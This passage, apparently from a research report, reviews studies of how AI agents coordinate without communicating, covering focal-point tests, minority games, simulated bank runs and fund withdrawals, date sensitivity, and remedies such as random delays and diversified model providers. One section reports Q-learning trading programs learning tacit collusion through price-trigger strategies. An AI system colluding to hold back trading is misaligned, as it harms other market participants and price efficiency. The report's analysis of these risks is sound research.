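In all these experiments, agents gained nothing directly by matching one another. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether models change their answers when they do. The researchers put 12 open-ended requests, such as naming any city in the world, to 301 people and 16 language models. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward only if they matched another participant of the same kind, or only if they differed. Each model answered each question 50 times under each rule, with no memory of its other answers. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer:

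| | Any valid answer | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies of the same model agreed 58% of the time when they had no reason to, so ordinary similarity could explain most of their success at matching. The rise to 72% when matching was rewarded is evidence that they also tried to predict each other. The true rise may be larger, because the prompts told models to think thoroughly only when matching or differing was rewarded. Adding this instruction to the version that rewarded neither lowered agreement to 45%.

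Models also changed their answers when they had a reason to match. They chose 1 only 5.8% of the time when any positive number would do, but 78.8% of the time when rewarded for matching. The letter "e" went from their fifth most common choice to half of their answers. Habit alone doesn't explain this change, because it would have produced "e" equally often under both rules.

In this experiment, the models coordinate without an outside signal. The number 1 and the letter "e" stand out by themselves, unlike any particular response to a storm headline. The experiment shows that models can form matching expectations about an obvious answer, but it doesn't show that they would attach the same meaning to an arbitrary headline.

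Telling models that they faced a copy of themselves raised agreement by only 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded and lowered it by only 2.0 points when differing was rewarded. These small effects suggest that the models made little use of the idea that a copy would probably do whatever they did.

Differing is harder for identical agents because nothing determines which agent should choose which answer. But if two agents each choose a letter at random, they differ 25 times out of 26. The models could produce enough valid answers to do this. When asked to list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, copies of the same model agreed only 12% of the time, compared with 26% when they simply tried to differ.

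A higher temperature also made copies differ more, but it made them worse at matching. Even at the most extreme settings, models on average were better than people at matching and worse at differing. Individual models varied greatly. When copies were rewarded for differing, those of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time and those of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93%.

Ballestero and colleagues collected these answers in November 2025, and some newer models are much better at choosing differently from their copies. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing a game once against copies of themselves, without communication. A score of 0 matched the result of the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, 1 was the best possible joint result and −1 was the worst. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0 in nearly all two-player games, including anti-coordination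 games, which reward players for choosing differently. Several of the 11 smaller models scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination games but did well in games that rewarded matching.

The success of the two stronger models is puzzling if the copies were identical, because identical agents can differ only by chance. The researchers ran the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, which may explain their success. Those numbers would be enough for each copy to choose a different role, like the account numbers in the earlier example of taking turns. Larger groups were much harder for the smaller models, most of which scored below 0 in team games with three possible actions. The researchers didn't test the two stronger models in teams.

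### A minority game among language models

Repeated play gives copies more chance to separate, since they can learn from past results. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) tested this with a pilot of the minority game, in which agents win by choosing the less crowded of two sides. Some of the 11 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw which side had won the last three rounds, its own choices and results in those rounds, and its total score. Agents gained 1 point for each win and lost 1 for each loss.

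| Agents using Pro | Average payoff with Pro | Average payoff with Flash-Lite | Correlation between Pro agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 | – |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | – |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | 0.22 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | 0.25 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – | 0.16 |

Average payoffs are negative because there are always more losers than winners. Eleven agents flipping coins would average about −0.25, so the weaker model did about as well as chance when it played alone. A single agent using the stronger model did somewhat better, but six agents using it did much worse than the agents they outnumbered.

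The recent results acted as a shared signal, and the Pro agents tended to respond to them in the same way. Their choices had correlations of about 0.24, far lower than in the forecasting test, but this was still harmful because six agents out of 11 form a majority whichever side they lean towards. The weaker agents' choices were almost unrelated to one another.

It is less clear whether the Pro agents were trying to predict the crowd. They chose against the weaker agents' usual side in only 54% of cases. Chong and colleagues calculated that six agents following a shared rule that ignored the crowd would do almost as badly as six that predicted the crowd correctly. The losses are therefore good evidence that the agents responded similarly, but weak evidence that they considered one another.

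The researchers also gave every agent a private random number that it could use or ignore. With two Pro agents, the correlation between them fell from 0.24 to 0.01, and with six it fell from 0.25 to 0.09. With three it hardly changed. But six Pro agents still did worse than the others, at −0.37 compared with −0.14, and a single Pro agent lost its advantage.

One reason may be that agents rarely used the number to randomize their choices. The Pro agents' choices matched the simple rule of picking side A for any number below one half in 58% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the researchers' mathematical model, randomizing preserves an advantage only if agents randomize more as more of them share the same language model. An agent that doesn't know how many copies it faces cannot easily choose how much to randomize.

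These results come from one pair of models and one prompt, with one to three runs per setting, including a single run for six Pro agents with random numbers. The single Pro agent's advantage was small and uncertain, so the pilot is better evidence that similar agents crowd together than that a stronger model wins when few agents use it.

### Do irrelevant details move all copies the same way?

If irrelevant details such as the storm headline always pushed models in the same direction, many agents could leave the fund even if none of them expected others to leave. The best-studied irrelevant detail is the date, which the software around many models adds to their hidden instructions.

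In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. One suggested that it had learned from its training text that people slow down at the end of the year. The developer Rob Lynch tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with instructions that set the date in either May or December. According to results quoted on Simon Willison's blog, the average answer was 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, with 477 answers for each, a highly statistically significant difference.

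Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, could not reproduce the result. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Arawjo objected that Lynch's statistical test assumed normally distributed lengths, and found no significant difference with a more suitable test. This objection is fairly weak, because averages of several hundred answers are usually close to normally distributed even if single answers aren't. The failed replication is more damaging. Science Times (2023) quotes an update in which Arawjo still found no effect with a sample of 240, which would probably have been enough to detect a difference as clear as Lynch's. At the time, Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the idea "not proven".

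Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) later tested dates much more thoroughly in *Dating the Model*. They ran nine models on standard tests, changing only the date, which ranged across 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 7.8 points on mathematics problems. Two dates picked at random would usually differ by less.

The multiple-choice results showed no consistent trend over the year and no sign of a seasonal slump. They measured accuracy, not length, so they don't directly test the claim about December. A given date moved two models' scores in the same direction only 51% of the time, about as often as expected by chance, even when the models came from the same family. The date therefore does not seem to move a mixed group of agents in one direction, at least on questions like these.

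Copies of one model can respond identically to the same input. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) compared dates between 2024 and 2026 on six models and four tests. For the typical combination of model and test, changing the date switched 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, and moving it by a single day switched 4.3%. Repeating a run with the same date and settings produced exactly the same text, so copies under those conditions would all switch together. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues similarly got identical scores when they tested GPT-5.1 twice on each of seven dates.

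But the copies in such a test also receive the same question, whereas real agents have different users, portfolios and instructions. Zahran and colleagues' results suggest that, because of these differences, the date would affect agents in different ways. Although 6.6% of answers switched, overall accuracy typically changed by only 2.3 points, because some answers became right while others became wrong. Each test had 96 questions, so switches in random directions would change accuracy by about 2 points. A new date might similarly lead some agents on the same model to leave the fund and others to stay.

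In the same results, the length of individual answers changed by 5–27% on average between two dates, depending on the model. Lynch used only one task, so even a real 5% difference in Lynch's experiment could have come from the particular combination of task and dates rather than from the season.

Random sampling and hardware also make deployed copies of a model respond less alike. Zahran and colleagues turned off random sampling, but many deployed agents use it. They also found that altering only the number of requests a machine processes together changed 4.2% of answers, about as many as moving the date by one day.

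A badly wrong date could have a larger effect on copies of certain models. One date in the year 3846 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general knowledge test by 36.5 points, as the model often refused to answer and questioned the date. But the researchers had searched for dates that would change the model's answers as much as possible. January 1 of 1970 and of 2000, the dates that a faulty clock is likely to show, affected accuracy no more than random dates did.

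The wording of the instructions and the order of the answer options can affect a model's accuracy as much as the date does. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy varied by 0.78% of its average with the date, 0.78% with the wording of the hidden instructions and 0.75% with the order of the answer options. Other changes to a prompt can have much larger effects. Zahran and colleagues cite earlier work in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points and reordering the examples in a prompt took models from near the best known performance to chance.

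The order of options is more likely than the date to lead different models to the same choice. Ballestero and colleagues note that language models tend to favour options that appear earlier in a list. If many agents read the same list of ten shares in the same order, a disproportionate number could buy the first because of this tendency. Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the options in their games for this reason, since two copies that always picked the first option would otherwise have seemed to coordinate.

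An agent that buys the first share on a list out of habit would buy it even if it knew nobody else would. The tests of dates and wording didn't reward models for matching each other, so the tests measure only such habits and don't show whether a model would follow an irrelevant detail because it expected other agents to follow it.

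## Do AI agents settle on the same equilibrium without communicating?

Researchers have also tested AI agents in games where each agent does best if it correctly guesses what the others will do. Some agents match one another's choices as well as people do, while others fail badly. The result depends partly on whether anything in the game makes one answer stand out.

### Obvious answers and arbitrary signals

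Suppose two people each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if their numbers match. Many people pick 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points, because they stand out and people expect one another to notice them.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that other researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants either just picked an answer, guessed what someone else would pick, or tried to match someone else. The score was the chance that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, random choices would score 1 and complete agreement would score 5.

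The main analysis covers seven models from three families. When they only had to pick an answer, the models agreed more than people did, but their lead shrank when everyone tried to match. They remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. On those, the models tended to favour options that were central in some way, while people used a wider range of cues. When the researchers asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or surpassed people on both sets.

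Longer reasoning didn't help agents choose the same option. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. This led to different answers because the researchers had shuffled the lists. But agents that read the same feed in the same order could match by choosing the first item.

In another test, two players divided disks on a board. If they agreed on who should get a disk, that player earned the disk's value, and if they disagreed, both lost 20% of that value. GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a simple program that gave each disk to the nearest player. Both players can see who is closer to a disk, so distance can help them choose different roles without exchanging messages.

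An arbitrary signal gives agents no clue to its meaning. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a sender sees a cat or a dog and its partner tries to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one costs them 10. The sender can turn on a light for free, but the two have never agreed what the light means. It can also pay 5 to remove a wall so that its partner sees the animal, which guarantees the pair a net 5. If the partner always guesses, using the light is better only if the sender is more than 75% sure that its partner will read it correctly.

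Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, so it did well with a copy of itself. But when it played with GPT-5.2, its partner decided the "natural convention" was for the light to mean a dog. Some other models turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so their partners learned nothing from it. Pairs of different models generally scored well below 5. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall.

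Models did worse when they were told they were playing with a copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. It acted as if a copy would understand the light, although it did not itself give the light a consistent meaning. Newer models are not reliably better, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

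The sender controls the light, so it is a message, but it poses the same problem as the storm headline in the ten-agent fund. Either meaning would work if both agents shared it. Some models also changed their choices when the researchers renamed the states of the light or translated the game into German, although the payoffs stayed the same. Agents that read the same story in different languages might therefore respond to it differently.

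### Do AI investors leave a fund together?

The closest experiment to the ten-agent fund is by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina* (2026), a working paper from the European Central Bank. A fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 are AI agents that can leave early and 20 always stay. Leaving pays 1. If *W* investors leave, staying pays

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1. The factor of 1.25 reflects the cost of selling in a hurry, because the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 for every 1 it pays out. If θ is 0.55, staying pays 1.10 when nobody leaves but only 0.72 when the other 29 agents all leave.

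Everyone should leave if θ is below 0.5 and stay if it is above about 0.77. In between, "all leave" and "all stay" are both equilibria. The researchers compared two kinds of agent in this range. One used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action in each situation and updates it by trial and error. These agents trained together for 500,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 25 times.

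| Strength of the fund (θ) | Payoff from staying if nobody leaves | Number of leavers at which both choices pay the same | What the Q-learning programs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1.04 | 6.7 | All left |
| 0.55 | 1.10 | 13.3 | All left |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 20.0 | All stayed |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 26.7 | All stayed |

The programs consistently switched from leaving to staying at a strength of about 0.56, where the two choices have the same average payoff if each of the other 29 agents tosses a coin. This makes sense because all the programs choose at random early in training, so each first learns the best reply to agents that choose at random. By the time they stop experimenting, they have all learned the same reply.

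The other agents ran on DeepSeek R1, a language model that reasons in text before it answers. Each of the 30 made one decision in a separate conversation. They all received the same prompt, and the researchers set the model's randomness to zero, yet in the middle range some left and some stayed.

To find out why, the researchers had another language model sort the written reasoning by what each agent expected the others to do. Agents stayed if they expected everyone to choose the better outcome, and left if they expected everyone to play safe, gave both actions equal odds or prepared for the worst. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why a model acted, but the agents calculated the tipping point almost perfectly, so bad arithmetic does not explain their different choices. Tiny numerical differences between runs seem to have been enough to make copies of the same model reason differently.

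The agents reasoned more alike in another version, where each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength. All 30 expected the others to leave if their estimates fell below some threshold, as the theory of global games predicts. Their different estimates still led them to act differently. In the round that the paper analyses in detail, the true strength was 0.55, and 16 agents left while 14 stayed. The paper's formula implies that 21 or 22 would leave on average at that strength, so 16 is rather low, though it is the result of only one round.

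In a further test, θ was the probability that the fund paid out, which left the average payoff from staying unchanged. The language models behaved almost exactly as before, but the learning programs left far too often, even when staying was better whatever the others did. Each time the fund failed, a program cut its estimate of the payoff from staying by 10%. After a few failures it stopped choosing to stay, so it never corrected its low estimate. Such programs could all leave a sound fund because they share this flaw in learning, without any of them predicting what the others will do.

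### Programs that saw a random number

An earlier study, *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (Yang, 2024), comes closest to testing a sunspot on AI agents of any kind. It simulated attacks on a currency, in which traders bet that a government will give up a fixed exchange rate. Two Q-learning programs each chose whether to attack. With Yang's standard settings, attacking cost 18. If both attacked, each won a prize worth 50 on average, while a lone attacker almost always won nothing. "Both attack" and "neither attacks" were therefore both equilibria.

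In most versions of the game, the programs received some information about the size of the prize. In one version, both received only the same random number, which was unrelated to the prize's size. They learned to attack regardless of the number.

Yang concludes that the programs are susceptible to market-wide sentiment. But two programs that attack after every number are ignoring the number, so it did not determine the outcome. Programs that received no information could also settle on attacking. This may be because attacking earns about 50/2 − 18 = 7 on average against a partner that still attacks at random half the time, while holding back earns 0. Both programs therefore tend towards attacking early in training. As in the fund, they probably learned the best reply to a random partner.

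When each program saw its own random number, some attacked after low numbers and held back after high ones. This could not help them coordinate, because the two numbers were independent. More likely, a program had a few bad results after high numbers by chance and learned to stop attacking after them.

The study also found that public information about the prize made the programs' behaviour harder to predict than private information did, as the thresholds for attacking that they settled on varied more between simulations. An earlier experiment found the opposite in people, apparently because they treated the public information as a focal point. A shared feed might therefore make simple learning programs respond to the same news less predictably than people would.

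### When agents can see the damage

The language models in the fund each made one decision, but over several rounds agents can also respond to the results of earlier choices. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested groups of 15 depositors, all running on the same model, who decided in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw from a bank. The bank paid withdrawals from its cash first and then by selling assets at a discount, and it could survive if the depositors stayed. Each depositor saw only its own position and the bank's public accounts from the previous round, and could not contact the others.

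The bank failed in 77% of the runs, or 27 out of 35 (five runs for each of seven models). With four of the models, it failed every time. The researchers also tested two other situations under the same conditions:

| Situation | What the agents had to do | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 15 depositors keep money in a bank | 27 of 35 |
| Debt rollover | 8 lenders renew their loans to a borrower | 29 of 35 |
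| Crowdfunding | At least 14 of 15 investors fund a project | 8 of 35 |

Crowdfunding failed least often, even though it needed almost everyone to join. An investor that hesitated did no immediate damage, and the others could still join later. In the bank scenario, each withdrawal forced the bank to sell assets at a discount, which left less for everyone else. So the agents could reach an outcome that required almost all of them, as long as early mistakes were reversible.

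The accounts contained real information about the bank, and depositors had good reason to leave as the accounts got worse, so these were not sunspot bank runs. The process resembles the price loops in market crashes.

Chance may have started some of the runs. Instead of choosing an action, each depositor gave a probability of withdrawing, and the simulator drew its action at random. Even if every depositor gave a probability of only 5%, at least one of the 15 would withdraw in the first round 54% of the time. All the others would then see the effect in the accounts. With only five runs per model, it is also hard to say how often any one model would fail. (The bank failed much less often when depositors could commit in advance to staying, as in one of the remedies that the researchers tested.)

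Rajan and Ruaño found more patience when they asked GPT-4.1 mini for a single decision in a laboratory bank run. It mostly chose to wait unless the bank was highly vulnerable. The two games are not directly comparable because their payoffs differ. Still, a model that would wait if asked once might withdraw after seeing a bank's cash shrink.

### What if the public record is wrong?

Agents may also respond to false information about one another. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Be Careful Who You Trust* with a Stag Hunt, a coordination game with a risky option and a safe one. In their main setting, five copies of a model took turns choosing to hunt stag or hare. A stag hunter earned 4 if at least three agents hunted stag and 0 otherwise, while a hare hunter always earned 2.

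The simulator secretly reversed some agents' choices, both in the public record and in the hunt itself. The hunt succeeded in 97% of rounds when one agent in five had its choices reversed, and in 12% when four in five did.

Most of this collapse came directly from the simulator reversing the agents' choices. If all five agents choose stag and the simulator reverses four of those choices, only one stag hunter remains. The false record did make agents choose stag less often, but in the groups with four agents reversed, the original choices would still have made the hunt succeed in 78% of rounds. There was no matching test of five-agent groups with an accurate record, so the full effect of the false record is uncertain.

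A news feed could make a similar error by reporting withdrawals from the fund that never happened. Unlike the storm headline, agents would take this report as evidence of what the others had done. Its effect would depend on how much they trusted it. The Stag Hunt agents could also communicate through the sentence they wrote to justify each choice, which agents that only read a feed can't do.

### How a market price became a signal

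*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes programs that learned to respond to a public signal nobody had set up for them. In the simulated market, a few Q-learning programs knew what an asset was worth and other traders didn't. If the programs all traded heavily on this knowledge, the price moved closer to the true value and their profits shrank. Each earned more if they all held back, but any one of them could earn still more by trading heavily while the others held back.

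The programs could see the previous round's price but not one another's orders. In some markets, they learned what economists call a price-trigger strategy. They limited their trading while the price stayed near the level that such restraint would produce, and traded heavily after it moved too far away. The heavy trading punished every program, including any that had abandoned the restraint first.

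For example, suppose each program earns 10 per round if all hold back and 6 if all trade heavily, and a lone heavy trader earns 14. A program that trades heavily alone gains an extra 4 in that round. If the others then trade heavily for three rounds, it earns 4 less in each, or 12 less in total. Holding back is therefore the better choice, even though the programs have no agreement and cannot send messages.

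The previous round's price has little direct effect on profits in the current round. It matters mainly because the other programs respond to it, so it works much like an extrinsic signal. But unlike a storm headline, which has no connection to the agents' behaviour, the price partly reflects what the programs have just done, so they can learn to draw useful information from it. A large price change often means that someone has traded heavily, and punishing that trader gives the programs a reason to trade less heavily.

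The strategy worked only in markets where there was little random trading and prices did not closely follow the asset's true value. With a lot of random trading, the price often moves even when every program has kept to the strategy, so it does not reliably show what the programs did.

In other markets, the programs still earned unusually high profits, but for a different reason. When other traders act unpredictably, the results of heavy trading vary widely. A program that lost money on heavy trading stopped doing it and did not learn that it would have been profitable on average. All the programs became cautious through this same learning error, as did the learning investors in the fund that sometimes failed to pay. The programs were not responding to a signal, but an observer could not tell this from their profits alone.

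All the programs used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say this helps produce both kinds of collusion but isn't strictly necessary.

### Why do the results disagree?

One reason is that learning programs practise together and language models usually don't. Thousands of shared rounds give the programs a common history, which can link their actions even without an outside signal. A language model making a single decision has to guess, and in the European Central Bank experiment it had several sensible ways to guess and no reason to prefer one. The learning results may therefore not apply to agents that start afresh each morning or meet different agents each time.

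Sharing a model helps agents coordinate only if the model has a strong default. Gemini 3 Pro always gave the light the same meaning, so its copies understood one another. DeepSeek R1 had no consistent expectation of what other investors would do, so its copies made different choices. Differences between users can weaken even a strong default. When Ballestero and colleagues gave models personas drawn from their human participants, copies agreed less often, whether or not they gained by matching.

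Coordination also depends on what agents lose when their choices don't match. Two agents that fail to name the same city only miss out on a prize. An investor that stays in a fund while others leave loses money it could have kept, so it may leave even if it thinks the others will probably stay. Agents that are equally good at predicting one another could therefore name the same city but still withdraw from the fund.

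Group size and the number of options also matter. Sinishaw and colleagues found that in two-player games, models did about as well with ten possible actions as with two, but in team games, a third action made coordination much harder. The team game most like the fund paid a reward only if each team had enough agents choosing the right action. With two actions, all 11 smaller models beat the Nash benchmark of 0, scoring 0.06 to 0.59. With three actions, they scored −0.02 to 0.24. Agents choosing among thousands of trades may find coordination harder still, unless the signal points to a particular trade.

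The studies measure different things. Aharon and colleagues count identical answers, Fu and colleagues count surviving banks, and Anand and colleagues partly judge whether agents follow the same rule. Agents can follow the same rule without acting alike, as the 16 leavers and 14 stayers did. They can also do harm without fully agreeing. With a fund strength of 0.55, staying becomes a mistake once 14 of the other 29 agents leave, so an even split is already bad for those that stay.

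### An experiment with an irrelevant headline

No published study appears to have given language-model agents a public signal that the agents knew was irrelevant. Yang tested simple learning programs, and Chong and colleagues gave the language models in their minority game private random numbers. The ten-agent fund would suit such a test, with a design similar to the one Fehr and colleagues used with people.

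Each agent would know the fund's payoffs. Some groups would see no headlines. In other groups, all ten agents would see the same randomly chosen headline each round, with a one-in-four chance that it was about a storm and otherwise about something neutral. In the remaining groups, each agent would get its own random headline. The instructions would tell agents that the headlines have no effect on the fund and whether everyone in their group sees the same one.

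If each agent sees a separate headline, the chance that at least four of the other nine see a storm in the same round is only about 17%, so an agent should still ignore its own headline.

The main measure would be how much more often agents leave after a storm headline than after a neutral one. Total withdrawals would not be enough, because cautious agents might leave whatever they read. The groups without headlines would show how often agents leave without a headline to prompt them.

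| What the agents do | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Leave after shared storm headlines but not after private ones | Coordination on the signal |
| Leave after both shared and private storm headlines | A quirk of the model, or a failure to understand that private headlines are separate |
| Leave equally often whatever the headline | Caution or another default, with no effect of the headline |
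| Ignore shared headlines at first but follow them in later rounds | A response learned from experience |
| Follow shared headlines in groups of copies but not in mixed groups | Expectations that depend on sharing a model |

A further test would pair one agent with nine programs that always stay, and tell the agent so. If the agent still left after a storm headline, it would be reacting to the headline itself, not to what it expected the others to do.

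Each version should include single decisions by agents without memory, to test whether models already share a response to storms. It should also include 40 rounds of repeated play, with the number of leavers announced after each round, to test whether groups can develop a shared response. The groups should include copies of one model, mixtures of several models, and copies given different users' instructions.

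The experiment would need many groups, because decisions within a group affect one another and so aren't independent evidence. If none of five groups followed the headline, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 45%. If none of 60 did, it would probably be below 5%. Sixty groups of ten agents playing 40 rounds would make 24,000 decisions, fewer than the 28,800 answers Ballestero and colleagues collected from language models for their main experiment.

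The researchers should also compare a story about investors leaving other funds with signals that suggest no action, such as a coloured square or a clock time. Agents that followed only the story would need a signal with an obvious meaning to coordinate, but if they also came to follow the square, almost any shared input could coordinate them.

Agents shown a single headline and nothing else may infer that they are supposed to use it. Some groups should therefore see the storm story among 20 others, as they would in a real feed. If agents followed the headline when it appeared alone but ignored it in a full feed, accidental coordination would require something to make the same story stand out to all of them, such as its place at the top of the list.

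## What would reduce accidental coordination, and at what cost?

Suppose a rule made each of the ten agents wait a random few minutes before withdrawing from the fund. After a storm headline, the withdrawals would no longer arrive in the same second, but all ten agents would still leave. Jitter of this kind changes when agents act, not what they choose, so it does more for an overloaded server than for a fund. Other causes need other remedies, and each remedy has a cost:

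| Cause | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared start times and selling rules | Random delays, trading in stages, varied settings | Slower reactions, and less benefit from acting together |
| Shared models and sources | Different models, different feeds, private randomness | Lower accuracy |
| False headlines | Confirmation from another source, reliable dates | Slower reactions to true news |
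| Fear that others will leave | Binding commitments to stay | Money that its owners can't withdraw |
| Falling prices that trigger sales | Trading halts | A possible rush to sell before the halt |

### Random delays and the British charger rule

British law already requires jitter in electric-car chargers. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021), a charger must by default wait a new random time of up to 600 seconds each time before it starts charging or changes its rate. The maximum must be remotely adjustable up to 1,800 seconds, and the owner can cancel the delay. The rule took effect on June 30, 2022, according to the UK government's *Electric vehicle smart charging*.

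Suppose 1,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts each are set to start at midnight. Without delays, demand jumps by 7 megawatts at once. If the delays spread evenly over ten minutes, demand rises by 0.7 megawatts a minute, which gives the grid time to respond. But if each car needs two hours of charging, all 1,000 are charging by 12:10 and demand still reaches 7 megawatts. The delays therefore prevent a sudden jump but do little about the midnight charging peaks that overload local equipment.

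Delays lower a peak only if they are long compared with the task. Many of an AI agent's tasks are short. If 1,000 agents each called a server for three seconds, spreading the calls over ten minutes would leave only about five running at any moment.

The UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), a consultation document, describes a loophole in the charger rule. Owners have the right to cancel the delay, and some companies took this as permission to let them turn it off permanently. The government proposed that owners should be able to cancel it for only one charging session at a time, and that heat pumps and home batteries should have similar delays. The trade body BEAMA (2026) replied that the draft regulations "cannot be implemented in their current form", although its objections covered the whole package, not just the delays.

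The existing rule also turns the delay off when a charger is providing a rapid-response service to the grid. In that case, it is useful for many chargers to act at once.

A driver loses almost nothing by waiting ten minutes to charge, because cheap electricity lasts for hours. An agent that waits to sell after real bad news may get a much lower price, so its user has a reason to turn the delay off. Delays can also separate traders who benefit from trading at the same time. In the earlier example, ten traders who all traded at 10:00 paid 1 cent each. If they had traded at random times over ten minutes, each would have paid about 9 cents on average.

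But slower trading might make runs less likely. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, analyse a market in which AI agents always get out if they try, while people succeed only with probability *p*. Let μ be the share of traders that are AI agents, *c* the cost of staying and *b* the benefit of staying if there is no crisis. When traders' private information is very precise, they run if the system's strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below

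(c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

With c/b at 0.4 and *p* at 0.5, this threshold is 0.2 if all traders are people and 0.4 if they are all AI agents. By the same formula, a rule that slowed agents to human speed would bring the threshold back to 0.2, but it would also trap some agents that had a good reason to leave.

### Varying the rules that make agents sell

Kohli tested several remedies in the simulated market of AI portfolio managers described earlier. The agents hold cash and 20 stocks, whose underlying price movements come from the returns of 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022. Half the agents follow the rule to sell in volatile markets, and 30% follow the rule to halve a client's holdings after large losses. All the agents estimate volatility with the same formula and normally complete their trades within a day.

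Kohli measures damage by "tail liquidation", the five-day fall caused by the agents themselves that is exceeded only 1% of the time. With agents managing 5% of the market, this was between 1.4% and 2%, depending on the set of runs. The table compares the remedies by their effect on this fall and on clients' yearly returns, adjusted for risk:

| Change to the agents | Tail liquidation | Clients' yearly return (percentage points) |
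|---|---|---|
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Give clients' selling rules different settings | −52% | −0.02 |
| Cap the agents' trading when it surges | −35% | 0.00 |
| All three | −63% | +0.36 |
| Ten equal model providers | 0% | +0.03 |
| More personalised views | +6% | +0.41 |
| Large random errors in each agent's views | +12% | −2.26 |

A cut of 63% would reduce a fall of 1.4% to about 0.5%. In a replay of the 2020 crash, with agents managing 10% of the market, combining a cap on trading with staged trades and varied settings reduced the extra fall from 8.6 to 2.5 percentage points. The cap was also much less intrusive in this combination. It applied on only 0.7% of days, compared with 15% when used alone.

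The best remedy depends on the selling rule. Varying the settings cut tail liquidation by 65% when every agent had a volatility rule, but had no clear effect when every agent had a loss rule. Spreading out trades cut it by 34% for loss rules and 19% for volatility rules. Kohli's explanation is that volatility rules mostly respond to real turbulence, which all agents see at once, however slowly they trade. Loss rules already trigger at different times because clients hold different portfolios, but each causes a large sale when it triggers.

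This is a simulation by a single author, with no data on real agents' trades. The remedies work on selling rules that Kohli built in, and varying the settings helps so much partly because the agents start with similar ones. The simulation also leaves out traders who would anticipate the agents' sales and either buy cheaply or sell first. However, the combined remedy still cut tail liquidation by 59–70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions about factors such as how strongly trades move prices and how many agents have selling rules. The gain for clients was less reliable, so it is safest to conclude only that the remedy had no measurable cost to them.

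### Would different models and sources help?

Kohli's agents also share opinions about which shares to buy. The average correlation between two agents' opinions is

(1 − h) × [s + (1 − s)H]

where *h* is the part of an opinion that is specific to the client, *s* is the part of the rest that all models have in common, and *H* is the chance that two clients use the same provider. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes *H* about 0.66. Kohli sets *h* at 0.4 and *s* at 0.48, so the correlation is 0.49. The effective number of independent agents then cannot exceed 1/0.49, or about 2.0, even with millions of clients. If the market were split equally among an unlimited number of providers, the limit would rise only to 3.5.

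According to Kohli, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue mathematically that nobody can diversify away the risk from shared models, so it has to be prevented in advance. Ross and colleagues found that averaging more models left much of the variation in the models' trades. Kohli accepts this limit and takes the value of *s* from Ross and colleagues' results. But Kohli disputes the limit's importance for market-wide falls, since shared opinions mostly move money from one stock to another. Replacing one dominant provider with ten equal ones changed tail liquidation by 0.2%, with a margin of error of 5 points.

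That result depends on opinions being mainly about which shares to hold. If many agents sold everything after a fake headline, as the three models in Wang and Saxena's tests did, their shared view would itself cause a market-wide fall.

Kohli's test of false news supports this concern. When the false news affected every provider's model, the market fell by about 1.2% with one dominant provider and 1.3% with ten equal ones. When it affected only one provider's model, the market fell by about 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents, but 0.19% if it served 10%. Using several providers therefore protects against a fault in one of them, but not against false news that affects them all.

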